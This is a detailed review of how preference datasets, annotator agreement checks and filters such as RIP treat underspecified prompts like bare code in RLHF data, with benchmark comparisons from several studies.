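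When rating how well a summary covered the code, the three models agreed with people at 0.46 to 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The figure for a human rater was 0.84 for Java code and 0.75 for Python. Even on summaries that all three people had scored identically, the models reached only 0.52 to 0.68. Across all three sets, the models were no more consistently accurate than the older judges in the original studies.

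The models seemed to do better than people on the summaries that divided people most. The models' agreement with the median human score was between 0.25 and 0.53, while agreement among the human raters was close to zero. Much of this advantage comes from how the researchers selected the summaries. If they keep only summaries on which two raters disagree, those two can never match, but a third rater, such as a model, may still match one of them.

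He and colleagues checked this by putting a human rater in the judge's place and letting the other two raters decide which summaries counted as contested. The human "judge" appeared to beat the other raters by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4 Turbo. A judge that appears to outperform people on items they disagree on may therefore not understand those items any better. However, all these raters knew what they were rating, so the study doesn't show how the newer judges handle prompts with no stated task.

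Forcing people to choose one answer can also distort these comparisons. If 60% of annotators choose the explanation of the bare code over the repair, the votes don't show whether they found only the explanation acceptable, or whether everyone accepted both responses and those 60% picked the explanation because they had to pick one.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, recommend letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. They tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They found that choosing a judge by its agreement with raters when raters had to pick one answer gave results up to 31% worse than choosing one by its agreement when raters could select every reasonable answer.

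Developers can also train a judge to predict how people's votes would split. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that this made a judge's stated probabilities more accurate and reduced its tendency to favour a response because of its position, without making it worse at tasks with objective answers. A prediction that 60% of people would prefer one response doesn't explain why they disagree, but a developer can use it to leave the pair out or give it less weight.

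### Telling noise from different readings

Majority voting makes sense if disagreement is mostly noise, meaning that one response is better and some annotators choose the other by random mistake. Even a low error rate can produce a lot of disagreement. If each of four annotators has an independent 10% chance of choosing the worse response, all four will agree only 66% of the time, so about 34% of pairs will have a split vote. This is close to the 39% in MultiPref, although MultiPref's definition of disagreement also excluded pairs with only slight preferences. The overall rate of disagreement is therefore weak evidence that annotators interpreted the prompts differently.

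The hand-labelled causes are better evidence. Different readings of the prompt contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements, while errors in a response, which some annotators may have missed, contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. But the researchers inferred these causes instead of asking the annotators.

Treating disagreement as noise can improve a model's benchmark scores. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each of the 227 annotators in MultiPref's training data is and gives less weight to the unreliable ones. Two models trained this way did better on AlpacaEval 2 than the same models trained with ordinary DPO. However, an annotator who consistently prefers a less common reading of a prompt could look much like one who makes mistakes. AlpacaEval 2 wouldn't reveal this, since it doesn't measure which users an answer would suit.

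Siththaranjan and colleagues find that hidden context can safely be treated as noise if it adds the same kind of independent random variation to the value of every response. Preference learning then ranks the responses correctly by their average value. Different readings of a prompt don't meet this condition because their effect depends on the response. For example, a user who wants a repair values the repair more and the explanation less.

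Repeating a judgement is one way to separate slips from different readings of the prompt. An annotator who made a slip will often correct it the second time, while one who read the bare code as a request for an explanation will probably prefer the explanation again. The same check can reveal noise in an AI judge. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges score each response ten times, and at least one in five scores differed from the judge's most common score for that response. Repetition won't reveal a mistake that an annotator or AI judge makes every time.

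The pattern of scores can also help distinguish random rating errors from different readings of the prompt. Random errors usually produce scores clustered around one value, while two readings can produce separate groups of high and low scores. But most preference datasets have at most three or four ratings per item, which is too few to show the difference reliably.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest running a small pilot study to find out whether clearer instructions resolve disagreement between annotators. If they do, the original instructions were probably at fault. They also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. In one study of violence on television, the rules were so detailed that raters put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

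The same could happen with underspecified prompts. If a developer tells annotators to treat all bare code as a request for an explanation, they will agree more often, but the labels will be no closer to what the users wanted. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that the method of combining votes determines which interpretations the model can learn from. Telling annotators what the user wanted would be a better test. If they then agree, the missing information probably caused the disagreement.

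*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how 300 people read preference pairs by having them move the mouse to reveal blurred text. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, contains 1,000 pairs, each judged by three people. Annotators returned to the prompt in only 26.1% of cases, compared with 38.4% for the response they eventually chose, so they usually didn't check the responses against the prompt a second time.

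Annotators who re-read tended to agree more, while agreement was lower when annotators read for longer or moved between sections more. A developer could use these patterns to find pairs that people struggled with, but a long reading time doesn't show whether the prompt was unclear or the responses were hard to compare. The researchers chose the pairs at random from a dataset of helpfulness comparisons, so they didn't test whether people behave differently when a prompt states no task.

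## How chat-log datasets screen prompts by rules and ratings

The simplest way to handle an unclear prompt is to let labellers skip it. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to try to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and to skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. They recognised that a prompt can imply a task without stating it, as when someone types the opening of a story and expects the model to continue it. Their instructions for the final evaluation also described asking for clarification as helpful when a request was too confusing. Under these rules, a labeller might skip a bare block of code but treat a film-style scene as a story to continue.

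Newer guidelines don't always let annotators skip unclear prompts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 human comparisons of responses to prompts from WildChat and ShareGPT. Annotators had to flag and skip a prompt if, for example, it contained personal information, asked for unsafe content or referred to an attached file that wasn't in the conversation. They had no flag for an unclear task, but they could tick a box if a response should have addressed an ambiguity in the prompt. The guidelines also say that a clarifying question is sometimes the best response.

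Under the same guidelines, annotators give the lowest correctness rating to a response that attempts the wrong task. If a prompt contains only code, an annotator who expects a repair could justify giving that rating to an explanation, and vice versa.

Most projects remove many prompts before any annotator sees them. Few of the filtering rules target unclear prompts, so their effect on these prompts is largely accidental.

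### Language and duplicates

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* starts with the version of WildChat's earlier one-million-conversation release that excludes toxic conversations, and lists how many conversations remained after each cleaning step.

| Step | Conversations left | Share removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 837,989 | – |
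| Remove exact duplicates | 826,319 | 1.4% |
| Keep only English | 474,405 | 42.6% |
| Remove openings that contain a common seven-word sequence | 301,396 | 36.5% |

The language rule removed the most, and it has little to do with clarity. Developers usually apply it because their annotators or researchers read only English. In their study of personalization, Zhang and colleagues went further and had a language model exclude conversations in which the user's messages contained any non-English text. This removes translation requests, which usually state the task plainly. Bare code probably passes a language check because most programming languages use English keywords.

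Annotators' skills also explain the one common rule that removes bare code. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took more than 95% of the prompts in *HelpSteer2* from ShareGPT and hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States. Because these annotators weren't programmers, the researchers used simple rules to drop any prompt containing a snippet of a popular programming language. The rules would remove code with a clear request, such as "find the bug in this code", as well as code with no question. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the researchers hired annotators with software engineering experience and included 8,857 coding comparisons. Bare code can therefore return to a dataset when the developer hires annotators who understand code, even though these annotators know no more about what the user wanted.

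Removing duplicates reduces how often an unclear prompt appears but normally leaves one copy in the dataset. Most methods look for exact copies. Tan and colleagues ignored differences in capitalization and spacing, and InstructGPT's developers looked for prompts that shared a long opening.

### Templates and heavy users

Template rules match text that many conversations share. One such rule removed about 70,000 Midjourney prompts from Yu and colleagues' data. Probably few of these were unclear, since their shared template states the task.

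The phrase filter in the table above is much broader. It removes a conversation if the user's first message contains any seven-word sequence that appears more than 100 times in the collection. "I want you to act as a" is seven words long and often begins requests, so the filter would probably remove many prompts that describe a task in detail. It may also remove prompts containing code that starts with a common run of import statements, whether or not the user asks a question about it.

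*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) applies a narrower rule to the larger WildChat-4.8M. This rule removes a conversation only if at least 50 conversations share the first seven words of its opening message and at least 15 share the first 12. Two requests that begin "I want you to act as a" but then name different roles would usually stay in the dataset. A separate rule removes any opening message that appears word for word at least 50 times, which probably includes "hi".

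The same paper excludes every conversation that mentions Natsuki, Sayori, Monika or Yuri, the four main characters of *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, to remove the work of one prolific user. The rule is crude because it also drops clear questions about the game and conversations with real people called Yuri. But it would remove many of the film-style scripts that make up the largest cluster of unclear prompts in Yu and colleagues' data, and none of the general rules targets those scripts so directly.

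Other projects instead limit how much of the data comes from any one user. InstructGPT's developers allowed at most 200 prompts per user. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped any hashed IP address with more than 161 conversations, along with addresses that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages. These rules excluded 3,099 addresses and about 677,000 conversations, or 21% of the public WildChat-4.8M release. If one person started the same story thousands of times, Hicke and Tomlinson's limit would remove all of those conversations, while InstructGPT's would keep up to 200.

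HelpSteer2's developers limited repetition by sorting prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampling evenly from each. If all the film-style scripts fell under one topic, they would make up about 0.1% of a dataset built this way, compared with about 4% of Yu and colleagues' prompts.

Zhang and colleagues' rule for finding scripted accounts flagged 5,777 users who repeated a stretch of text in at least eight messages, or in at least five if it also made up more than 40% of the text being checked. The rule could mistakenly flag a programmer who pastes the same program into eight messages while trying to fix it. The later messages may well be where the programmer explains what was wrong with the code.

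### Placeholders, missing context and length

Publishers of chat logs sometimes replace names with placeholders such as "NAME_1". Tan and colleagues removed every conversation containing a placeholder, because the hidden text might have held key information about the user's preferences. This makes sense for their benchmark, which tests what a chatbot remembers about a person. Applied to preference data, the rule would discard many prompts that are clear without the name, and it would miss prompts where the user left out necessary information.

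Peng and colleagues came closer to a rule for missing information when they built a set of 186,000 rated responses from WildChat. They wrote patterns to exclude messages that depend on something outside the conversation, such as "Read the information from this document". They also excluded messages that needed images, web searches or other tools. Rules like these work when the user mentions the missing item, but code with no question passes because it doesn't mention anything missing.

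The same researchers dropped messages of fewer than five words. This rule would remove the four-word "alignment in excel vb.net", but also the three-word "Prove Pythagoras's theorem", which is clear. It would keep "Write script for delegating fb group", which has six words. Length is a poor guide to clarity because the missing information can be a single word. For example, adding "explain" to a long block of code would identify the task but barely change the length.

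The table applies some of these rules to three logged prompts, going by the wording of each rule.

| Rule | Five lines of Python imports | "alignment in excel vb.net" | Scene in a literature clubroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code snippets (HelpSteer2) | Removed | Probably kept | Kept |
| No common seven-word sequence | Removed if the imports are common enough | Kept | Probably removed |
| No *Doki Doki Literature Club!* characters | Kept | Kept | Removed |
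| No references to outside material | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| At least five words | Kept | Removed | Kept |

Each prompt fails at least one rule, but never for lacking a task. A developer who used only the last two rules would keep both the code prompt and the scene prompt.

### Ratings of complexity and difficulty

A language model can read the whole prompt, so it should be able to notice when a request is missing, but developers often ask it to rate something else. For HelpSteer2, an Nvidia model rated each prompt's complexity from 1 to 5, based on the number of instructions and constraints. A story premise with no request contains neither and should get a 1. The researchers then sampled equally from all five levels, except that they gave the top level double weight. If every level had enough prompts, those rated 1 would make up a sixth of the sample. The aim was to include more prompts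 that were demanding, and simple prompts could be included whether or not they were clear.

Benchmark designers have been more selective because they want prompts that separate strong models from weak ones. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Arena-Hard researchers started with about 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and had a language model check each one against seven criteria. These included specificity (whether the prompt asks for a specific output), complexity, problem-solving and the need for specialist knowledge. The researchers also grouped the prompts by topic, kept 250 topics with high average scores, and took two prompts from each.

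This is one of the few screens that directly penalise a prompt for not stating what the user wants, but specificity counts for only one point in seven, so a prompt can fail that test and still score six. A long program with no question, for example, might earn points for technical content and complexity.

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) instead filtered WildChat tasks by difficulty, removing those that several language models all rated as easy. GPT-4 Turbo then summarised what each user wanted, and human reviewers used the summaries to help them remove nonsensical tasks. A summary can make an unclear prompt look sensible, for example by describing a block of code as a request for a review when the user never asked for one. Some unclear prompts did get through, including the eight that Zhang and colleagues identified in *Diverging Preferences*.

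A prompt's difficulty appears to be largely unrelated to its clarity. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the difficulty and quality of prompts in two large training datasets, and found almost no relationship between the two ratings. Selecting hard prompts is therefore unlikely to remove many unclear ones.

### Ratings of prompt quality in open training data

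One of those two datasets comes from Tulu 3, a training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024. Its developers combined real requests from WildChat and other sources with prompts written by GPT-4o. Djuhera and colleagues report that the developers also removed text that overlapped with test questions and applied simple quality rules, leaving about 940,000 examples. For Olmo 3, a later recipe from the same institute, the developers sorted prompts by topic and reduced the number of basic greetings and image requests. Sorting by topic can remove greetings, but a prompt containing only code would be classified as programming and kept.

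The other dataset, SmolTalk, has about 1.1 million examples, mostly synthetic, and is used to train small models. Both datasets are for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate one good response instead of choosing between two. The results are still relevant to preference data because they compare prompt quality with response quality.

Djuhera and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to rate each prompt in Tulu and SmolTalk from "very poor" to "excellent". More than 80% of the prompts in each dataset were "good" or "excellent", and about 10% were "poor" or "very poor" because they lacked context or had unclear instructions. That 10% is lower than the 22.9% of unfiltered WildChat prompts that Yu and colleagues' raters marked as low quality. However, the two studies used different scales, and many of the prompts in Tulu and SmolTalk are synthetic. A model asked to write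 a prompt will rarely leave out the request.

In conversations with a single exchange, responses to better prompts received better scores. In longer conversations, responses to low-quality prompts often scored well too. Djuhera and colleagues explain that when the opening message was ambiguous, a later one usually clarified what the user wanted. In Tulu, 95% of conversations have a single exchange, while 70% of those in SmolTalk have more than one.

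### Bad responses or a biased scorer

The link between prompt quality and response scores has at least two explanations. A model that has to guess the task will sometimes guess wrong, so its responses may actually be worse. Or the scorer may mark down any response to an unclear prompt, even a sensible one.

The second explanation is plausible because of how developers train reward models. In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues point out that a reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula learns only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Anyone could add a number to its scores that depends only on the prompt:

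$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)$$

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the original score for response *y* to prompt *x*, and *f*(*x*) can be any function of the prompt. The extra term cancels when the model compares two responses:

$$r'(x, y_w) - r'(x, y_l) = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

In the earlier example, the best response to the bare code scored 8.1 and the worst scored 3.0. A reward model that gave them 5.1 and 0 would predict the same preferences. Training doesn't prevent a model from scoring every response to bare code three points lower, so a low average score for unclear prompts isn't good evidence that the responses are bad.

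This objection applies to Djuhera and colleagues' results only if a reward model of this type produced the scores. Responses in single exchanges received a real number with no fixed range, as a reward model would give, while those in longer conversations received a rating from 0 to 5. The different scales also weaken the comparison between short and long conversations. The long ones suggest that an unclear opening needn't lead to a low score, but the scorer had access to the user's later clarification, so the request may no longer have been unclear when the response was scored.

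A better test would hold the response fixed and change the prompt. If an explanation of some code scores much higher once the prompt says "explain this", the original score was probably low because the prompt lacked a request. People who knew what the user wanted could then judge whether the original responses were good. Until someone runs such a test, both explanations seem likely to be partly right.

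If a reward model's scores include a penalty that depends only on the prompt, the penalty lowers the scores of the chosen and rejected responses by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. A rule that removes prompts whose responses score below a fixed threshold could therefore discard prompts with good responses.

### Training on the highest-rated prompts

Djuhera and colleagues also tested whether selecting by quality improves a model. They took a representative sample of about 100,000 examples from each dataset. From these samples, they built a combined set of about 80,000 examples that had an "excellent" prompt and a high-scoring response. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on all three sets.

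The selected data generally did better than the Tulu sample but worse overall than the SmolTalk sample. It scored 66.64% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 65.88% for the Tulu sample. It was more than two points worse at following precise instructions and clearly worse at writing code. A smaller model, SmolLM2-1.7B, improved at following instructions but again tended to do worse on code.

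The drop in coding may mean that strict ratings remove useful coding prompts, which often consist of terse text and pasted material. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since a quality threshold can remove more of one subject than another. The researchers later considered task type as well as quality. The resulting dataset, TuluTalk, has 14% fewer examples than Tulu and 27% fewer than SmolTalk, and matches or beats both on key benchmarks. Neither experiment isolates the effect of unclear prompts, because the selection also used response scores.

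### Agreement between annotators

The last screen comes after people have rated the responses. For HelpSteer2, three annotators rated each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The average was 3.41 annotators, which implies that about a fifth of the samples needed the extra two. The researchers kept the ratings from the three annotators who agreed most, and removed the sample if those ratings for either response still differed by more than two points. This final step removed about 10% of the samples. Over the whole project, the researchers and their contractor discarded about half of all individual annotations.

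Annotators' agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 at the start to 0.706 during the project, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Among other changes, the researchers had told annotators how to rate helpfulness when a prompt's instructions were unclear. The final filtering raised agreement to 0.791.

HelpSteer3-Preference uses a similar method for direct comparisons. Three to five annotators rate each pair from −3 to 3, excluding zero, to show which response is better and by how much. Wang and colleagues keep the three votes that agree most, and drop the pair if those votes span more than two points or if any annotator says that neither response is valid. The table shows the outcome for some possible votes on the bare code, with positive numbers favouring an explanation and negative numbers favouring a repair.

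| Votes | Three votes kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, −2 | 2, 2, −2 | Removed |
| 2, 2, −2, −2 | Two from one side, one from the other | Removed |
| 2, 2, 2, −2, −2 | 2, 2, 2 | Kept as a clear win for the explanation |
| 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1 | Kept as a tie, but not used to train the reward model |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | Kept as a clear win for the explanation |

The third row shows a weakness in the rule, which never excludes a pair with five votes for being too contested. At least three of any five votes must favour the same response, and votes for the same response are never more than two points apart. If three annotators read the code as a request for an explanation and two read it as a request for a repair, the dataset records a clear preference and drops the two dissenting votes.

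The last row shows an unclear prompt that no measure of agreement can catch, because every annotator made the same guess.

The rule also removes clear prompts. The researchers say that strong disagreement suggests that annotators missed something important or that the task was too subjective, and many creative requests fit the second description. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues traced only about a fifth of disagreements to underspecified tasks, so most of the pairs that such a screen removes probably had clear tasks.

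High agreement in a published dataset is partly a result of this selection. HelpSteer3-Preference reports agreement of 0.890. Zhang and colleagues calculated only 0.389 for HelpSteer2 when they included the pairs that the public release leaves out. The two figures describe different datasets, and the second comes from differences between separate ratings, which are noisier than direct comparisons. But a developer who sees only the filtered labels could easily conclude that annotators rarely disagree about what a user wanted.

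## Removing prompts by measuring the responses they produce

Ratings of a prompt's wording often fail to catch a missing request, and checks on annotator agreement work only after people have judged the responses. Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), a method Yu and colleagues presented at ICML in July 2025, decides whether to keep a prompt by measuring the best and worst responses a model gives to it, without considering the prompt's wording. A prompt that doesn't state its task can make those responses short, poor or uneven, but so can many other things.

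### Two hypotheses and three measures

RIP rests on two hypotheses. One is that low-quality prompts, such as unclear or contradictory ones, tend to produce low-quality responses. The other, examined earlier, is that they produce responses of more variable quality. Yu and colleagues turn these hypotheses into three measures of a preference pair:

- The rejected score, which is the reward for the rejected response. A low score counts against the prompt.
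- The rejected length. A short rejected response counts against the prompt.
- The reward gap between the two responses. A wide gap counts against the prompt.

The researchers also chose these measures for reasons unrelated to prompt clarity. Earlier studies had found that pairing the best response with a random one can work as well as pairing it with the worst, that response length is linked to the trained model's performance, and that pairs with small gaps work better for DPO training. A filter built on these measures could therefore improve training even if it failed to identify unclear prompts.

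RIP adds one step to the pipeline described earlier. After pairing the best and worst of the 64 responses to each prompt, the researchers compute the three measures, set a threshold for each, and train only on the prompts that pass all three.

In symbols, the set of prompts that RIP keeps is:

$$S = \big\{x \;:\; r(x, y_l) \ge \tau_1,\;\; \mathrm{len}(y_l) \ge \tau_2,\;\; r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) \le \tau_3\big\}$$

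The researchers tried thresholds at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each measure. Their best model used the median for all three: a rejected score of at least 0.126 on the scale of the reward model ArmoRM, a rejected length of at least 1,878 (apparently in characters), and a gap below 0.042.

Their table of thresholds reverses the last condition, giving it as a gap greater than 0.042. This is almost certainly a misprint. The same table gives the condition as a gap of at most 1 for the experiment with an AI judge, and training only on the half of the prompts with the widest gaps lowered the validation score from 0.1831 to 0.1799.

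Of the 20,000 prompts, 4,538 passed all three measures. If the measures were independent, one in eight would have passed, or 2,500. More passed partly because the measures are correlated. For example, a higher rejected score narrows the gap between the chosen and rejected scores unless the chosen score rises at least as much.

### Four prompts in the filter

The scores and lengths below are invented, but the thresholds are the real ones.

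| Prompt | Best score | Worst score | Length of worst response | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare code, with varied responses | 0.158 | 0.081 | 190 | 0.077 | Removed |
| Bare code, which the model always explains | 0.155 | 0.131 | 2,100 | 0.024 | Kept |
| "Explain each function in this disassembled code" | 0.160 | 0.134 | 2,600 | 0.026 | Kept |
| "What is the capital of France?" | 0.170 | 0.150 | 31 | 0.020 | Removed |

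In the first row, the best response explains the code and the worst asks the user what they want. The prompt fails all three tests. In the second row, the model interprets the same code the same way every time, so its worst response is a long, fairly good explanation. RIP keeps the prompt, although the user may have wanted the code fixed.

The last row shows the opposite error. The question is clear, but a good answer is much shorter than 1,878 characters, so the prompt fails the length test regardless of its other measures.

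### The main test on WildChat

Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on the pairs for the 4,538 surviving prompts and compared it with the same model trained on all 20,000. They also tested several other ways to select prompts. Two of these had Llama 3.1-405B-Instruct rate the prompt itself, one as useful or not useful and the other on a scale from 0 to 5. Two more used InsTag, a model that labels the topics and intentions in a prompt, to select for complexity or variety. Another removed prompts whose chosen and rejected responses had few words in common.

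| Selection | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| No filter, with a milder rejected response | 20,000 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Prompt rated useful | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Prompt rated from 0 to 5 | 15,963 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| InsTag complexity | 10,000 | 46.3 | 39.0 | 42.4 |
| InsTag variety | 9,952 | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.4 |
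| Shared words in the two responses | 9,904 | 49.0 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates. RIP improved all three results with less than a quarter of the prompts. Models trained on unfiltered prompts did worse than RIP at every dataset size tested, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers enlarged the original pool until 20,000 prompts passed the filter, the AlpacaEval 2 result rose only to 58.5.

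RIP's advantage over the other methods depends heavily on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2 it beat the next-best filter by 8.8 points. On Arena-Hard it led the shared-words filter by 0.5 points and the filter that kept prompts rated useful by 1.1 points, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals in both cases. On WildBench, filtering by 0-to-5 prompt ratings came within 0.4 points of RIP. For some uses, reading the prompt may therefore work nearly as well as measuring the responses.

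The second row of the table shows the result of keeping every prompt but using the 25th-percentile pairing described earlier. This alone produced more than half of RIP's improvement on Arena-Hard and nearly three quarters on WildBench, but no improvement on AlpacaEval 2. Some of RIP's benefit may therefore come from avoiding very bad rejected responses, which a developer can do without removing any prompts.

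It probably isn't the whole explanation, because prompt selection still helped when the researchers also applied the filters to pairs that already used the milder rejected response. Filtering by rejected score raised the validation score from 0.1842 to about 0.1868, and filtering by gap raised it to 0.1860.

### Other models and scorers

The researchers repeated the test with a larger model and with different sources of scores. Each cell below shows the result before and after filtering.

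| Model and scorer | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B, reward model | 40,000 → 17,725 | 54.3 → 67.7 | 70.5 → 82.9 | 55.3 → 58.8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, filtered using the 8B model's responses | 40,000 → 18,184 | 54.3 → 64.5 | 70.5 → 76.7 | 55.3 → 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, AI judge | 16,837 → 5,999 | 40.1 → 44.3 | 41.1 → 42.5 | 42.5 → 43.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, human ratings in HelpSteer2 | 10,161 → 5,081 | 25.2 → 34.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 37.1 → 39.5 |

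The improvement for the 70B model is at least as large as for the 8B model on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Choosing the large model's prompts using the small model's responses saves computation and still helps, but the Arena-Hard score is 6.2 points lower than when the large model's own responses are used. If RIP measured only a prompt's clarity, it should matter less which model wrote the responses. The difference suggests that RIP also measures how well a prompt suits the model in training, although a stronger model's responses may just be a better guide to clarity.

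When the AI judge scored the same model's responses, Arena-Hard and WildBench each rose by only 1.4 points, compared with 5.2 and 4.1 with the reward model. Part of RIP's success on WildChat may therefore depend on the scorer.

The best HelpSteer2 result doesn't use the reward gap, although it looks like the strongest confirmation because people rated the dataset's responses. Filtering beat the 405B model's ratings of the prompts, which reached 27.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 29.5 on Arena-Hard, but the table of thresholds lists only one condition for this experiment, a rejected length of at least 1,303. Even if the filter used the reward gap, it would be a poor measure of how much one model's responses vary, because HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, drawn from a pool of ten models.

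### Writing new prompts from the survivors

A developer can also have a model write new prompts, using those that pass the filter as examples. Yu and colleagues call their version Self-RIP. They give Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct eight randomly chosen examples at a time and have it write new tasks in the same style. They discard any that closely resemble an existing prompt, generate responses to the rest, and filter again. For comparison, they also generated prompts from unfiltered WildChat examples, a method known as Self-Instruct.

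| Examples shown to the model | Filter on the new prompts | Prompts used | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | No | 20,000 | 49.1 | 38.5 | 41.0 |
| Unfiltered | Yes | 16,261 | 58.3 | 40.9 | 44.1 |
| Kept by RIP | No | 20,000 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 44.8 |
| Kept by RIP | Yes | 18,812 | 60.2 | 42.1 | 42.5 |

The full method gave the highest AlpacaEval 2 score in the study. But filtering the new prompts a second time lowered the Arena-Hard score by 1.6 points and the WildBench score by 2.3, so the claim that both rounds of filtering are important holds only for AlpacaEval 2. A set of 256 examples scored 58.9 on AlpacaEval 2, nearly as high as all 4,538.

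For these synthetic prompts, the filter again used only the rejected response's score and length, not the reward gap. With the same two thresholds, 34% of the WildChat prompts passed, compared with 81% of the prompts written from unfiltered examples and 94% of those written from examples that RIP kept. Even when the examples include unclear prompts, the model seems to write tasks to which it can give long, highly scored answers. Training on the synthetic prompts avoids most unclear requests but moves the data away from what real users write.

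### How much the reward gap adds

The gap is the only one of the three measures that directly represents variability. Removing it from the filter shows how much it contributes.

| Filter | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2 without length control | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 48.4 | 45.9 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Rejected score and length | 6,762 | 57.1 | 52.9 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
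| All three measures | 4,538 | 57.8 | 57.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

Rejected score and length account for 8.7 of the 9.4 points gained on AlpacaEval 2 and nearly all of the gain on WildBench. Adding the gap contributes 0.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.1 on WildBench. But it adds 4.3 points to the win rate without length control. Longer answers can raise that figure, so most of the difference may reflect length. The researchers don't report the length of the two-measure model's answers, which would help settle this.

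This comparison may understate the importance of variability, because it counts only what the gap adds to the other two measures. When the researchers tested each measure alone, keeping the better half of the prompts, all three raised the validation score by almost the same amount. The table also shows how many low-quality prompts remained, as rated by the two language models, and how many prompts received at least one safety refusal.

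| Filter | Validation score | Low-quality prompts | Prompts with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1831 | 22.9% | 12.27% |
| Rejected score | 0.1857 | 10.4% | 0.04% |
| Rejected length | 0.1857 | 13.9% | 0.02% |
| Reward gap | 0.1854 | 17.7% | 8.07% |
| All three measures | 0.1898 | 8.9% | 0.00% |

A narrow gap is therefore a decent sign that a pair will be useful for training, but a weak sign that the prompt is good. If the gap filter kept exactly half the prompts in both columns, 28.1% of the prompts it removed for wide gaps were low quality, compared with 17.7% of those it kept. About 72% of the removed prompts were acceptable to at least one rater. Under the same assumption, the rejected score separates the prompts better, since 35.4% of the prompts it removes are low quality, compared with 10.4% of those it keeps.

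The shared-words filter's results add some support for the second hypothesis, since the filter compares the wording of the responses and doesn't use their scores. Keeping prompts whose best and worst responses shared more words raised the Arena-Hard score by 4.7 points and the WildBench score by 2.2. But it barely changed the AlpacaEval 2 score, and two responses that share few words may still carry out the same task.

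Yu and colleagues say that prompts whose responses differ widely aren't necessarily low quality. They suggest that such prompts are less helpful when they also lack detail. This claim is narrower and more plausible than the general rule that high variance means a prompt is bad.

### The cost of removal

The same figures give an estimate of what the full filter removes. If 22.9% of the original 20,000 prompts were low quality, there were 4,580 of them, and about 404 survived. RIP therefore removed roughly 91% of the low-quality prompts, but it also removed about 11,300 of the other 15,400. Low-quality prompts made up only 27% of the prompts it discarded, slightly more than their 22.9% share of the original data.

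These numbers are based on ratings that miss some bad prompts, but they suggest that most of the discarded prompts were removed for some reason other than low quality. Examples include the clusters described earlier of requests for very short replies and requests for comic stories that Llama tended not to write in detail.

The filter's minimum length removes almost every prompt whose correct answer is a name, a number or a single sentence, and any prompt whose lowest-scored response is a brief clarifying question. The remaining data therefore has few examples that teach a model to tell a good short answer from a bad one. The trained model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were slightly shorter on average (2,048 characters, compared with 2,134 without filtering), but the benchmark doesn't test whether the model can still be brief when a user asks it to be.

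The same rule explains why the filter removed every prompt that drew a refusal, since refusals are usually short and score poorly. Yu and colleagues present this as a possible safety benefit. It could also reduce safety, because the training data then contains no examples in which refusing was the better choice. They did not evaluate safety and say that future work should.

Response-based filtering also takes a lot of compute. Sampling 64 responses for each of 20,000 prompts means generating and scoring 1.28 million responses, or about 282 for every prompt kept. A developer who plans to use best-vs-worst pairing must generate responses for the kept prompts anyway, but more than three quarters of the responses are for prompts that the filter discards.

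### What the benchmarks leave out

All three benchmarks favour prompts with a definite request. Arena-Hard's designers gave prompts credit for specificity, and WildBench's reviewers removed tasks that made no sense. A model could improve on both while getting worse at responding to a block of code with no question. The study does not measure how the trained models respond to the kinds of prompts that RIP removes.

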